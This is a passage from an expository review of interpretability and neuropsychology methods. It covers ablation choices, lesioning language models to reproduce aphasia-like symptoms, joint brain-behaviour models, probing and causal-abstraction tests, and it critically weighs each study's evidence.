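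A null result in a small model is therefore a poor guide to what the same ablation would do in a larger one. The study covers only one kind of sentence, and the trend may not continue beyond 12 billion parameters. The share of the deficit that reached the output also tended to rise with model size in a second family of models when the researchers damaged the heads by storing their weights less precisely.

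### What to put in place of a component

The result of an ablation also depends on how researchers carry it out. Later components still need an input where the removed component's output would have been, so researchers have to supply a replacement value. Suppose a unit's activation is 4 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 6 when it is plural. Suppose also that a later component adds 3 × (activation − 5) to the plural verb's lead in score over the singular verb. Without an ablation, it adds −3 for a singular subject and +3 for a plural one.

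- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, so the later component adds −15. This is a much stronger signal for a singular verb than any real sentence would produce.
- Mean ablation sets the activation to its average, 5, so the later component adds nothing.
- Resampling uses the activation from another, randomly chosen sentence. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, the later component adds the right value half the time and the wrong one half the time.

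In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish deletion, which removes information about the current text, from spoofing, which inserts misleading information. All three methods delete the same information, but zero ablation and resampling also mislead the later component. Mean ablation avoids this here, although an average can also be a value that the unit never takes. *Circuit Breaking*, a 2023 study that used zero and mean ablation, acknowledges that resampling might be better.

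To minimise spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant value that least disturbs the model's predictions, and call this optimal ablation. No other method that ignores the current text can do less damage on average, so they attribute any extra damage to spoofing. They compared the methods in GPT-2 small on the same name-completion task. The last column shows how much of each method's measured damage remained under optimal ablation, for the median attention head or feed-forward layer.

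| Method | Replacement for the activation | Damage remaining under optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 11.1% |
| Mean ablation | Average over the task's texts | 33.0% |
| Resampling | Activation from another text | 17.7% |

For a typical component, then, almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from the inserted value, not from the missing information. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that, as a consequence, researchers who ablate everything outside a selected part of a model have to keep more components to maintain good performance when they use zero ablation.

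Whether optimal ablation is the right choice depends on the question. If a head adds the same 2 units to the output for every text, zero ablation removes this contribution, while mean ablation preserves it exactly and optimal ablation can preserve it too. A researcher who wants to know what information the head carries should ignore this constant part, but it should be counted when the question is what would happen if the head were missing.

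On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling all give doses that the experimenter doesn't control. If true and false statements are equally common, mean ablation is close to neutral on average, but not for each statement. For example, if a unit's activations for the two statements are 3.2 and 2.8, its contrast is 0.4, and inserting an average of 3.4 gives a dose of +2. Resampling from a balanced set of statements gives doses near +1 or −1, so it leaves the signal intact about half the time and otherwise reverses it. Some of the apparent noise in self-repair may come from this variation.

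The choice of ablation method sometimes makes little difference. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) compared setting activations to zero with halving them in an image-recognition network, and found similar effects on the output. A null result is more convincing if several methods produce it. If it appears only under mean ablation, the component may still make a constant contribution.

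### Effects in only one kind of measure

A one-sided result is an effect that appears in behaviour or in internal measurements but not in both. Researchers may detect activity in a part but find no deficit after damage to it, find a deficit after damage to a part where they detected no activity, or find a difference in behaviour without a matching internal difference.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found an example of activity without a deficit. For each of 1,000 questions, they scored a model's attention heads and feed-forward layers by combining changes in activity with an estimate of their influence on the answer. They then ablated the components that scored in the top 10 per cent for at least half of the questions, and compared the harm with that from ablating a random set with the same numbers of heads and feed-forward layers. In five models, the chosen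 components recurred consistently across Boolean logic questions, but ablating them did little more harm than ablating the random set.

The recurrence shows that the components regularly respond to such questions, but not that the models need them. The components' activity may be a by-product, or other components may compensate for their loss. A strong response in a brain region can also reflect effort. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* makes this point about comparisons between the two sides of the brain, where the more active side may be working less efficiently. Li and Subramani measure the extra harm relative to the control, so their result would also be low if the random set did just as much damage.

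The backup heads in GPT-2 small illustrate a deficit without detected activity. They seem to matter little in measurements of the intact model, but removing them after the name movers does serious harm. This shows that the damaged model needs them, but not that the intact model does. In brains, a deficit without detected activity can also occur because the scanner missed a weak or widely distributed response, or because a lesion cut fibres that pass through the region to connect other parts.

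The Transmitter's *Brain's sex differences are subtle and contradictory, large MRI study finds* describes a behavioural difference without a matching internal one. Researchers analysed scans of 455 men and 523 women who performed seven tasks. On individual tasks, activity differed between the sexes by small to moderate amounts in 85 per cent of 360 cortical regions, but these differences did not correspond to the differences in performance. Armin Raznahan, one of the investigators, concluded that fMRI "is not catching" the brain signal behind the behavioural differences.

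That conclusion is reasonable, because a difference in performance must have some physical cause, but the study doesn't establish what it is. Raznahan suggests that it could lie in deeper circuits, connections, receptors or the timing of activity. Carla Sanchís Segura, a psychobiologist commenting on the study, says that researchers can prove that a difference exists but not that it doesn't. They can't prove that the difference is exactly zero, but an equivalence test could show that the difference in a particular region is smaller than a stated amount. It couldn't show that the region does the same thing in both groups.

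| Result | Example | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity without a deficit after damage | Components that recur across Boolean logic questions | The part responds during the task | Whether the activity is a by-product, other parts compensate or the test is too weak |
| Deficit without detected activity | Backup heads in GPT-2 small | The behaviour depends on the part under the conditions tested | Whether the measurement missed its activity, the part works only after other damage or the lesion cut a connection |
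| Behavioural difference without a matching internal one | Men's and women's performance on seven tasks | Something differs that the internal measure did not capture | Which process differs, and where |

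## What has damaging language models shown about their organisation?

When damage does change a model's behaviour, researchers have to work out what the change shows about the damaged part. In 2026 several groups borrowed a method from the study of aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort, in short phrases that often lack grammatical words and endings, but they understand others fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little, and understand others poorly. If damage to different parts of a model caused similarly distinct problems, the differences might reveal how the work of producing language is divided among those parts.

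### Severity changes the kind of error

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, damaged LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B, a model that accepts pictures and text. They took one of its 40 layers at a time and multiplied randomly chosen weights by 1 + ε, where ε is random noise. They varied the share of weights changed and the amount of noise, then asked the model to name pictures and complete sentences from clinical tests.

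With 10 to 20 per cent of the weights altered and little noise, most answers stayed correct. With 30 to 50 per cent altered, most errors were wrong words, either related in meaning to the right answer or unrelated to it. With 60 to 90 per cent altered, the model increasingly gave no answer. The kind of error therefore depends on how severe the damage is, as in this invented example:

| Damage | Wrong word | No answer |
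|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Mild | 30% | 5% |
| Severe | 10% | 80% |

Severity alone can explain all three rows, even though they form a reversed association. As damage increases, wrong words become more common, then less common as silence replaces them. If the mild damage was in layer 10 and the severe damage in layer 30, a researcher might conclude that the two layers do different jobs, because each lesion causes more of one symptom. The rate of a symptom is therefore a poor measure for a double dissociation. The number of correct answers on each of two tasks is better, since more damage should lower both.

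### Attention damage and feed-forward damage

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, took more care over severity. They studied five models with about 1 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each layer of these models has four weight matrices for attention and three for the feed-forward network. They set 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the weights to zero in one matrix at a time, covering every matrix in every layer. Because they tested every one of these matrices, they could not have created a difference by choosing which ones to damage.

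The damaged models answered 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, which tests short descriptions, comprehension, and the repetition of words and sentences. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each of 112,426 responses for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning, false starts and going off topic. The researchers had previously compared its labels with those of human experts on 561 texts.

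Feed-forward damage caused at least one symptom in 59.4 per cent of responses and attention damage in 56.8 per cent. To compare the mixtures of symptoms, Roll and colleagues matched lesions by model, layer and percentage of weights removed, then calculated

distance = √(sum over all symptoms of (feed-forward rate − attention rate)²)

The distance was 3.73 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.45 to 5.66). Removing the whole matrix increased it to 8.05 points. The difference had the same direction in all five models and for 18 of the 20 prompts.

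This is good evidence that the two kinds of damage have different effects, but it is not a clear double dissociation. Six symptoms were more common after feed-forward damage, by 2.20, 1.70, 1.58, 1.23, 0.92 and 0.87 points. The largest differences were in unclear meaning, stock phrases and wandering off the topic. These six alone give a distance of 3.65. If both calculations use the same responses, no other symptom can have been more common after attention damage by more than about 0.8 points. Roll and colleagues describe attention damage as disproportionately impairing fluency and the sounds of words, but this may only mean that those symptoms make up a larger share of a slightly smaller total.

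In a more informative additional check, the researchers compared attention and feed-forward lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, and the symptom profiles still differed. When the totals are equal, if one symptom is more common after feed-forward damage, another must be more common after attention damage. Overall severity is therefore a less likely explanation, although the researchers acknowledge that they could not match the harm perfectly across all models and layers. The percentage of weights damaged is only a rough guide to harm, since feed-forward matrices are usually larger than attention matrices.

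### Do the effects depend on depth and model size?

Roll and colleagues also found that the effects depended on which layers were damaged. Missing grammatical words and endings were most common after damage to the earliest layers, while several problems with meaning were most common after damage to the first half of the model. False starts and errors in the sounds of words peaked when the damage was about 60 per cent of the way through the model. Damage beyond about 70 per cent of the way through had almost no effect.

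Other results agree only in part. In Fridriksson and colleagues' model, errors of meaning peaked after damage to layers 8 to 20 of 40, also in the first half. But the first five layers were comparatively robust, whereas Roll and colleagues found early layers the most necessary. In another 2026 study of picture naming, Yang and colleagues found that damage to late layers led to invented words, which Roll and colleagues found mainly after damage to the first half. These studies used different models, tasks and kinds of damage, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

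The effects of damage also depend on the model's size. In a model with 7 billion parameters, Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms after damaging a single layer, perhaps because of self-repair. When they damaged several layers at once, removing 25 per cent of one type of feed-forward matrix caused repetition loops in 41 per cent of responses, while attention damage caused them in about 2 per cent. The contrast between feed-forward and attention damage therefore reappeared, but these tests covered too few kinds of damage to establish that the full symptom profiles, or the effects of depth, are the same in larger models.

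### Targeted damage and random damage

Researchers can damage only the parts of a model they think matter for a particular kind of aphasia. They then need to know whether the same amount of damage elsewhere would have had the same effect.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) included this control in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*. They compared OLMo, an ordinary transformer, with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of OLMoE's 16 layers contains 64 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to eight of them. The researchers expected such a model to have more specialised parts. They damaged whole experts in OLMoE and hidden feed-forward units in OLMo.

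To choose the units, they trained copies of each model on the speech of people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. They scored every weight by

importance = sum over training steps of |gradient × weight|

The gradient measures how much a small change in the weight would change the model's prediction error. A unit's score is the total for its weights. The researchers then returned to the original model and damaged the highest-scoring units, up to 2 per cent of all units (about 20 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts). They either set the units' outputs to zero or replaced their weights with random values.

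They tested the models on the parts of the Western Aphasia Battery that can be given as text. The battery combines scores for spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into a total out of 100, and a total below 93.8 counts as aphasia. The undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so even slight damage could put them below the cutoff.

Targeted damage lowered the total more than random damage to the same number of units, and the gap was widest for the largest lesions. The method therefore finds units that matter more than average, but they may matter for language in general, not aphasia in particular. For example, an expert that helps to process almost every sentence would score highly during training on speech from people with or without aphasia, and losing it would impair almost any task. A better control would choose units in the same way using healthy people's speech.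 If damaging those units were just as harmful, the results would not support a specific link with aphasia.

In OLMoE, damaging the Wernicke units lowered the total score faster than damaging the Broca units, while in OLMo the two curves converged. Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the mixture-of-experts model separates the two conditions better. A total score can't establish that, because the Wernicke experts may be more important overall. Separate scores for speech and comprehension would be a better test. If the analogy with aphasia holds, Broca damage should leave the model with better comprehension but worse speech than Wernicke damage.

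Asked "How are you today?", OLMoE with Broca damage answered only "Yes", while OLMo with Wernicke damage replied "You are not an AI model." These answers fit the intended kinds of failure, but a few replies to one greeting are weak evidence of a general pattern.

In another experiment, units were ablated one at a time to test whether the model still preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. In OLMoE, the chosen experts mattered more for some grammatical constructions than for others. In OLMo, the effects were more diffuse, and the Broca and Wernicke units had very similar profiles. The difference might reflect specialisation in OLMoE, but an expert is also much larger than a hidden unit, so the effects of ablating it are easier to detect.

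AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, asked whether models have units specialised for language as a whole. They adapted a brain-imaging test that contrasts reading sentences with reading lists of invented words, and selected the units that responded much more strongly to sentences. Across 18 models, ablating these units severely impaired performance on language tasks, while ablating random units did not. This shows that the selected units are unusually important for language, but to show that they are specialised for it, researchers would also need to find other abilities that survive the damage, and even that would be only a single dissociation.

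### Searching for a chosen type of aphasia

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct way to choose what to damage. The researchers studied 11 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They first trained a classifier on transcripts of people telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The classifier sorts text into healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, a category combining two other types of aphasia, or machine failure. For the last category, the researchers used 259 garbled outputs, nearly all from damaged models.

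They then searched each model for attention heads whose loss would produce the type they wanted:

1. Ablate each head alone, and rank the heads by how probable the classifier thinks the chosen type is.
2. Ablate the highest-ranked heads together, adding one at a time, until this probability exceeds 50 per cent.
3. Restore as many heads as possible while keeping the probability above 50 per cent.

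The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. It found a lesion that produced some form of aphasia in all 22 pairings of model and task, one that produced Broca's aphasia in 15, and one that produced Wernicke's aphasia in 17. The researchers conclude that distinct language functions depend on discrete circuits.

Success on the original task is weak evidence for this, because the search kept trying combinations of heads until the classifier accepted one answer. The classifier can also accept odd examples. One damaged model's explanation of how to make a sandwich was "You have to ask for it!" The classifier gave this complete, grammatical sentence a 66.5 per cent probability of being Broca's aphasia.

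A fairer test is whether the same lesion produces the same type of aphasia on prompts not used in the search. The Broca and Wernicke lesions did so in only 1 of 184 answers. Still, across all 54 successful lesions, the median score on short comprehension and repetition questions fell from 8.5 to 4 out of 15, and the models also became worse at general-knowledge questions. The search therefore found heads that affect language broadly, but not circuits whose loss reliably causes a particular type of aphasia.

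The lesions also differed greatly in size. The search removed 578 of Pythia-6.9B's 1,024 heads to produce Broca-like speech on the Cinderella task, but only one to produce Wernicke-like speech. The model answered none of the 15 short questions correctly after the first lesion and 8 after the second, two more than before it was damaged. Any difference in the effects of such lesions could therefore reflect the amount of damage.

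For a given model and task, the Broca and Wernicke lesions shared a median of 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller lesion. Overall, they had three times as many heads in common as chance would predict. The researchers take this as evidence that the two kinds of breakdown are "entangled". Two features of the search could contribute to the overlap:

- A head that disrupts an answer in any way may make it less like healthy speech, and so raise the probability of both types. The effects of individual heads on the two probabilities had a median rank correlation of 0.93.
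- Many heads have no effect when ablated alone, so they tie in the ranking. In Llama-2-13B-chat, this was true of more than 1,300 of 1,600 heads on the Cinderella task. The search adds tied heads in the same order whichever type it is looking for, which can give large lesions the same heads.

The researchers also restored the normal activity of one head at a time while a damaged model read the prompt. In the median lesion, restoring any one of 83 per cent of the heads removed the chosen type of aphasia. But the classifier labelled 80 per cent of the resulting answers as machine failures and only 13 per cent as healthy speech. The aphasia-like answer seems to depend on a precise combination of damage, which is further reason to doubt that the lesion corresponds to a lost language function.

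The category for machine failures is still a useful improvement, because a comparison that allows only for types of aphasia can misclassify gibberish as aphasia. The researchers retested an earlier method by Chengcheng Wang and colleagues, which also uses gradients to choose weights but evaluates the results by their similarity to patients' speech. The classifier labelled 35 of the 47 answers machine failures.

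### Steering towards aphasic speech

The same researchers had more success on new prompts when they left the model intact and changed its activity, a method called steering. They recorded the model's average activations as it read patients' transcripts, subtracted the average for healthy people's transcripts, and added the difference to one layer's activations as the model wrote. The classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, compared with 1 of 139 for lesions in the same models.

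Human experts also judged the steered answers. The table shows how many answers to new prompts at least one of two experts assigned to each type.

| Steering | Labelled Broca's | Labelled Wernicke's |
|---|---|---|
| Towards Broca's | 44 of 76 | 9 of 76 |
| Towards Wernicke's | 13 of 77 | 44 of 77 |

The scores cross, but an expert can't label the same answer as both Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia, so raising one score tends to lower the other. The result shows that the model's activations distinguish the two styles of speech well enough for the model to imitate them on new topics, but not that the model needs different parts to avoid each style.

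### Translating a model's errors into brain damage

Besides comparing symptoms, Fridriksson and colleagues asked what brain damage would produce their model's errors. They used data on picture naming from 214 stroke patients and on sentence completion from 184. For each of 24 brain regions, they fitted a linear regression that used the proportions of different errors a patient made to predict how much of the region the patient had lost. In patients left out of the fitting, the regressions explained at most 26 per cent of the variation in damage to a region.

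They then entered the damaged model's errors into the regressions to predict a brain lesion. To check the prediction, they averaged the actual lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's. In 67.1 per cent of 1,987 naming conditions and 68.3 per cent of 2,228 sentence-completion conditions, the prediction resembled this average more closely than it resembled the average lesion of five random patients. The mean improvement in correlation was only 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

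This check provides little evidence about the language model, because it could succeed with errors from any source. If someone invented a set of scores in which 30 per cent of answers were errors of meaning and 5 per cent were errors of sound, the regressions would predict damage typical of patients with many errors of meaning. The five closest patients would have similar scores, and their lesions would tend to resemble the prediction because the regressions were fitted to data from those same patients. Comparing the model's errors with invented ones would be a better control than comparing similar patients with random patients.

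The same problem affects the study's most striking result. The predicted damage was relatively greater in the brain's ventral language pathway for conditions with many errors of meaning, and in the dorsal pathway for those with many errors of sound. Fridriksson and colleagues warn that this split may come from the patient data, which already link these errors to the two pathways. The very small p-values, such as 5 × 10⁻²⁴ for naming, don't resolve this. Their calculation also treats thousands of conditions as independent, although all come from one model and the same patients. Two of the researchers own stakes in companies that hold patents related to the method.

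| Question | Wang and colleagues | Fridriksson and colleagues | Roll and colleagues | *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a double dissociation? | No, only a total score | No, only different types of error | Two symptom profiles, with little crossing in the main comparison | No, the intended types rarely appear on new prompts |
| Was severity matched? | By number of units, but not by harm | No, but severity varied systematically | By layer and percentage of weights, with a further check by number of symptoms | No, lesions ranged from 1 to 578 heads |
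| What was the control for choosing parts or matches? | Random damage of equal size | Random patients, although the model damage was itself random within each layer | None needed, since every matrix was tested | Eight other methods of choosing what to damage |
| Could the selection method have built in the result? | Partly, since it favours generally important units | Yes, for the match with brain lesions | No | Yes, on the original tasks |
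| Do the findings repeat across models? | Decline in both models, but separation in only one | One model tested | Yes in five small models, partly in larger ones | Some form of aphasia in all 11, particular types less often |

### What resemblance to human aphasia shows

Systems with different architectures can make similar errors when damaged. A person who calls a sheep a goat may have lost some knowledge of what distinguishes the animals, while a model might make the same mistake because it learned from text in which the two words appear in similar contexts. Both systems have to choose between related words, so damage to either can make a related word more likely. The similarity may therefore come from the task and the language rather than from how either system is organised.

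The resemblance is also limited. Roll and colleagues applied the same symptom checklist to 6,000 texts from people with and without aphasia.

| Symptom | Human texts | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Symptoms also combined differently in people and models. In a smaller set of texts that experts had labelled, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three did in models. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted a classical type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model texts did. Roll and colleagues suggest that human aphasia depends heavily on how people learn and process language, and that damage to a language system does not always produce it.

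That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. A stroke often damages several neighbouring regions that share a blood supply, so two symptoms may occur together because the processes behind them are close together in the brain, even if they are separately modifiable. Damage to a single weight matrix has no equivalent effect. Some differences also come from how the models produce text. Always choosing the most probable next token encourages repetition loops, and models that write in tokens have no direct counterpart to assembling the sounds of a word.

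Fridriksson and colleagues propose a better test that starts with individual patients and looks for the model damage that best reproduces their errors. If damage to one set of layers consistently gave the best match for patients who struggle with meaning, and damage to another set did so for patients who struggle with sounds, the model would have a division that parallels the human one. The test would be more convincing if researchers chose the layers using one task and then used them to predict the same patients' errors on another. Even then, a match would show that the two systems divide functions similarly, but not that they carry them out in the same way.

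## How can performance, internal activity and intervention be combined in one test?

If damaging part of a language model changes its behaviour, the behaviour depended on that part, but the change rarely shows what the part was doing. Recordings of internal activity can show what information a part carries, but the system may never use that information. Researchers can make up for some of these weaknesses by combining the two methods. The loosest way is to check that recordings and damage point to the same part. A joint model is stricter, because one set of hidden quantities has to account for both behaviour and activity. In the strictest test, researchers transfer internal activity from one case to another and predict the exact answer the system should then give.

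### Activity and damage in the same place

The use of the visual cortex in Braille reading, mentioned earlier, is an example. In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues scanned blind people as they read Braille, and found activity in the primary visual cortex. This could have been a by-product of, for instance, picturing the letters. A year later Leonardo Cohen and colleagues disturbed the visual cortex with magnetic pulses while people identified letters by touch. Blind people made more errors, but sighted people did not, so the pulses were not simply distracting. In 2000 Roy Hamilton and colleagues described a woman, blind from birth, who could no longer read Braille after strokes damaged both sides of her visual cortex, although her sense of touch seemed otherwise unchanged.

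The scans show that the region is active during reading, and the pulses and strokes show that reading depends on it. But together they don't show what the region contributes, which could be recognising patterns of dots, identifying letters or something to do with words.

Recordings from a brain region and the effects of damaging it may reflect different processes. Suppose a region is used both to picture the letters, which doesn't help the reader, and to track the finger's position, which does. If people also track their finger in the comparison task, subtracting one scan from the other leaves only the activity for picturing letters. But damage to the region impairs reading because the reader loses track of the finger. A researcher who assumed that both results came from the same process might wrongly conclude that reading requires picturing the letters. *Functional imaging and neuropsychology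 findings* (2003) argues that, in poorly understood domains, researchers can relate the two kinds of finding only through a model of normal cognition.

### One set of parameters for brain and behaviour

A joint model makes the connection between brain and behaviour explicit. As before, let v be the rate at which evidence accumulates in the diffusion model, and let β be the size of the response in a brain region. A simple joint model has three parts:

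- (v, β) ~ bivariate normal with means μᵥ and μᵦ, standard deviations σᵥ and σᵦ, and correlation ρ
- choices and reaction times ~ diffusion model with rate v
- brain signal = β × expected shape of the response + noise

Each person, or each trial, has its own v and β. The researcher fits all three parts at once, so the brain signal helps estimate v, and the choices and reaction times help estimate β. *Behavioural and neural indices of perceptual decision-making in autistic children* uses a model of this form, but with a measure from scalp electrodes instead of the scanner's signal.

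If ρ isn't zero, the brain signal also helps to predict behaviour:

predicted v = μᵥ + ρ × (σᵥ / σᵦ) × (β − μᵦ)

Suppose v has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, β has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and ρ is 0.6. On a trial where β is 2, the predicted rate is 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.26. With the earlier diffusion model values, the mean reaction time at this rate is about 555 milliseconds, compared with 610 at the average rate. A model of behaviour alone would predict the average rate for every such trial.

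Turner, van Maanen and Forstmann (2015), in *Informing Cognitive Abstractions Through Neuroimaging*, tested how much a joint model improves prediction. Their version also includes the starting point of each decision, which reflects a bias towards one of the answers, and the activity of 34 brain sources. They generated 400 artificial trials, fitted the joint model and an ordinary diffusion model to the first 200, and predicted the hidden quantities for the other 200. The joint model could use the brain activity from each new trial to make its predictions.

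| Hidden quantity | Correlation with prediction, behaviour only | Correlation with prediction, joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of accumulating evidence | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Starting point | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The gain is clear but modest, since a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in the rate. The test also favoured the joint model, because Turner and colleagues had used it to generate the data. They then applied both models to real data from 17 people who judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. They report that the joint model was also better at predicting data left out of the fitting (cross-validation).

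Another advantage concerns noise. Researchers often estimate v and β separately and then calculate the correlation between the estimates. Errors in either estimate make this correlation too small:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of v × reliability of β)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in the estimates that isn't error. If the true correlation is 0.8 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the expected correlation between the estimates is 0.4. A joint model estimates the errors along with the other quantities in the model and can correct for them.

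Stevenson, Miletić and Forstmann (2026), in *Building bridges between brain and behavior*, found a case in which joint modelling changed the conclusion. They reanalysed an experiment in which people judged the direction of moving dots and rated their confidence. In people whose rate of accumulating evidence varied more with confidence, activity in the right nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain, also varied more with confidence. The joint model estimated this correlation at 0.87, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.07 to 0.97. Separate estimates would have shown no credible correlation. The interval is very wide, and only this one of the 20 correlations of this kind had an interval that excluded zero, so the result needs replication.

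A joint model can fit well even when the brain region has nothing to do with the decision, because ρ can be estimated as zero. Evidence for a connection comes from a nonzero correlation and better predictions of new data. Even then, ρ doesn't show that the region sets the rate, since something else, such as tiredness, might lower both the region's activity and the rate. According to an abstract in MathPsych's *Computational Model-Based Cognitive Neuroscience*, joint models of this kind are limited in their ability to infer causes.

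### Is the readable information used?

In an artificial network, researchers can intervene on the information itself, but they first have to establish that it is there. A successful probe may be misleading evidence of this. For example, a powerful probe that learns to label words as nouns or verbs might be memorising the labels of individual words.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this called a control task. They gave each word an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be in category 1 and "run" always in category 2, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Since the labels have no linguistic meaning, the probe can succeed only by memorising them.

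selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe (invented figures) | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Large nonlinear | 97% | 94% | 3 points |

The large probe is slightly more accurate but provides weaker evidence about the network, because it can learn almost any labels. High selectivity makes it less likely that the probe memorised the labels, but the network may still not use the information the probe finds.

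Yanai Elazar and colleagues addressed that question in 2021 with amnesic probing, which deletes the information and checks whether the network's answers change. A linear probe finds a direction w in the network's activity that distinguishes nouns from verbs. If w has length 1 and h is an activation vector, the researcher removes that direction by calculating

h′ = h − (w · h)w

For example, if h is (5, 0) and w is (0.6, 0.8), then w · h is 3 and h′ is (3.2, −2.4). The probe's reading of h′ is 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0, and it would be 0 for any other word too. The researcher trains a new probe on what remains, removes its direction too, and continues until no linear probe does better than guessing. The rest of the network then runs on the altered activity. The researcher also removes the same number of random directions to measure how much harm any deletion of that size would do.

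Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT, a model that predicts missing words. How accurately a probe could read a property did not predict how much deleting that property hurt the model's performance. Deletion therefore provides information that probing can't, but it has the usual limits of an ablation, and a linear method can leave nonlinear traces of the property behind.

Neither method settled how powerful a probe should be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) write in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the probing literature never resolved the trade-off between a probe's complexity and its accuracy. They argue that the same trade-off returns when researchers choose where and how to intervene on a network, although researchers had hoped that intervening, instead of only reading from the network, would get past the problem.

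### Swapping one value for another

Deletion tests whether a network needs some information, but doesn't predict what the network should do with different information. Interchange interventions do predict this. They are a form of activation replacement that starts with the researcher's hypothesis about the steps of the computation.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. A researcher hypothesizes that it first calculates x + y and then adds z, and that a particular site in the network holds x + y.

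1. Run the network on a base input of 1, 2, 3. The answer is 6.
2. Run it on a source input of 4, 5, 6, and save the activity at the site. If the hypothesis is right, this activity represents 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the activity at the site with the saved activity.

The network should now add 9 to 3, the base input's z, and answer 12. That answer is wrong for both inputs, so it would be hard to explain as general damage or as a complete switch to the source input.

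An answer of 12 would still not establish that the site holds x + y. Each source number is 3 higher than the corresponding base number, so replacing any two of them raises the total by 6, and the site could hold the sum of another pair. A different source input can distinguish these possibilities.

| What the site holds | Answer with source 4, 5, 6 | Answer with source 4, 7, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
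| y + z | 12 | 17 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x alone | 9 | 9 |
| The total | 15 | 20 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs. They usually measure interchange-intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. If the network matches the hypothesised algorithm under every relevant swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It is an abstraction because it leaves out most of the network's detail, and causal because the match has to hold when researchers change the variables. Testing every swap is impractical, so researchers usually estimate the score from a random sample of inputs, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025). Méloux and colleagues also found that several algorithms can match one network perfectly.

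### Finding a variable that is spread over several units

The value of x + y may not have a hidden unit of its own. Suppose s stands for x + y, and two hidden units carry mixtures of s and z:

h₁ = 0.8s − 0.6z

h₂ = 0.6s + 0.8z

Suppose also that the network's answer is 0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which equals s + z. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives h₁ = 0.6 and h₂ = 4.2, and the source input (4, 7, 9) gives h₁ = 3.4 and h₂ = 13.8.

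| What the researcher transfers | h₁ | h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 4.2 | 6 |
| First unit | 3.4 | 4.2 | 6.56 |
| Second unit | 0.6 | 13.8 | 19.44 |
| The combination 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂, which equals s | 7.0 | 9.0 | 14 |

Swapping either unit alone does not produce the predicted 14, but the swap works if the researcher first rotates the axes so that one of them measures s. The function that converts the units' activity into these new coordinates is called an alignment map. The researcher applies the map, swaps the coordinate that measures s, and reverses the map to convert the result back into unit activity.

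Nobody knows the right rotation for a real network in advance. A method called distributed alignment search trains a rotation so that swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts as often as possible, then tests it on inputs not used in training.

### Maps that can match anything

A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that, without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can match any network that performs the task, given a few assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, and that for each possible answer, every layer has some pattern of activity that would produce it.

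As a simplified example, suppose a network stores its three inputs as the digits of one number, so 1, 2, 3 becomes 123, and then adds all three digits in a single step, without calculating x + y. A nonlinear map can convert 123 into three coordinates, x + y = 3, y = 2 and z = 3. The researcher replaces the first coordinate with 11, taken from the source input 4, 7, 9. When x + y is 11 and y is 2, x must be 9, so reversing the map gives 923. The network adds these digits and answers 14, as the hypothesis predicts, even though only the map added x and y.

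The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train such maps. In one experiment, a small network was given two pairs of items and had to answer "true" if the items matched in both pairs or in neither, and "false" otherwise. A nonlinear map reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of more than 80 per cent even when the network's weights were random. Guessing would give about 50 per cent.

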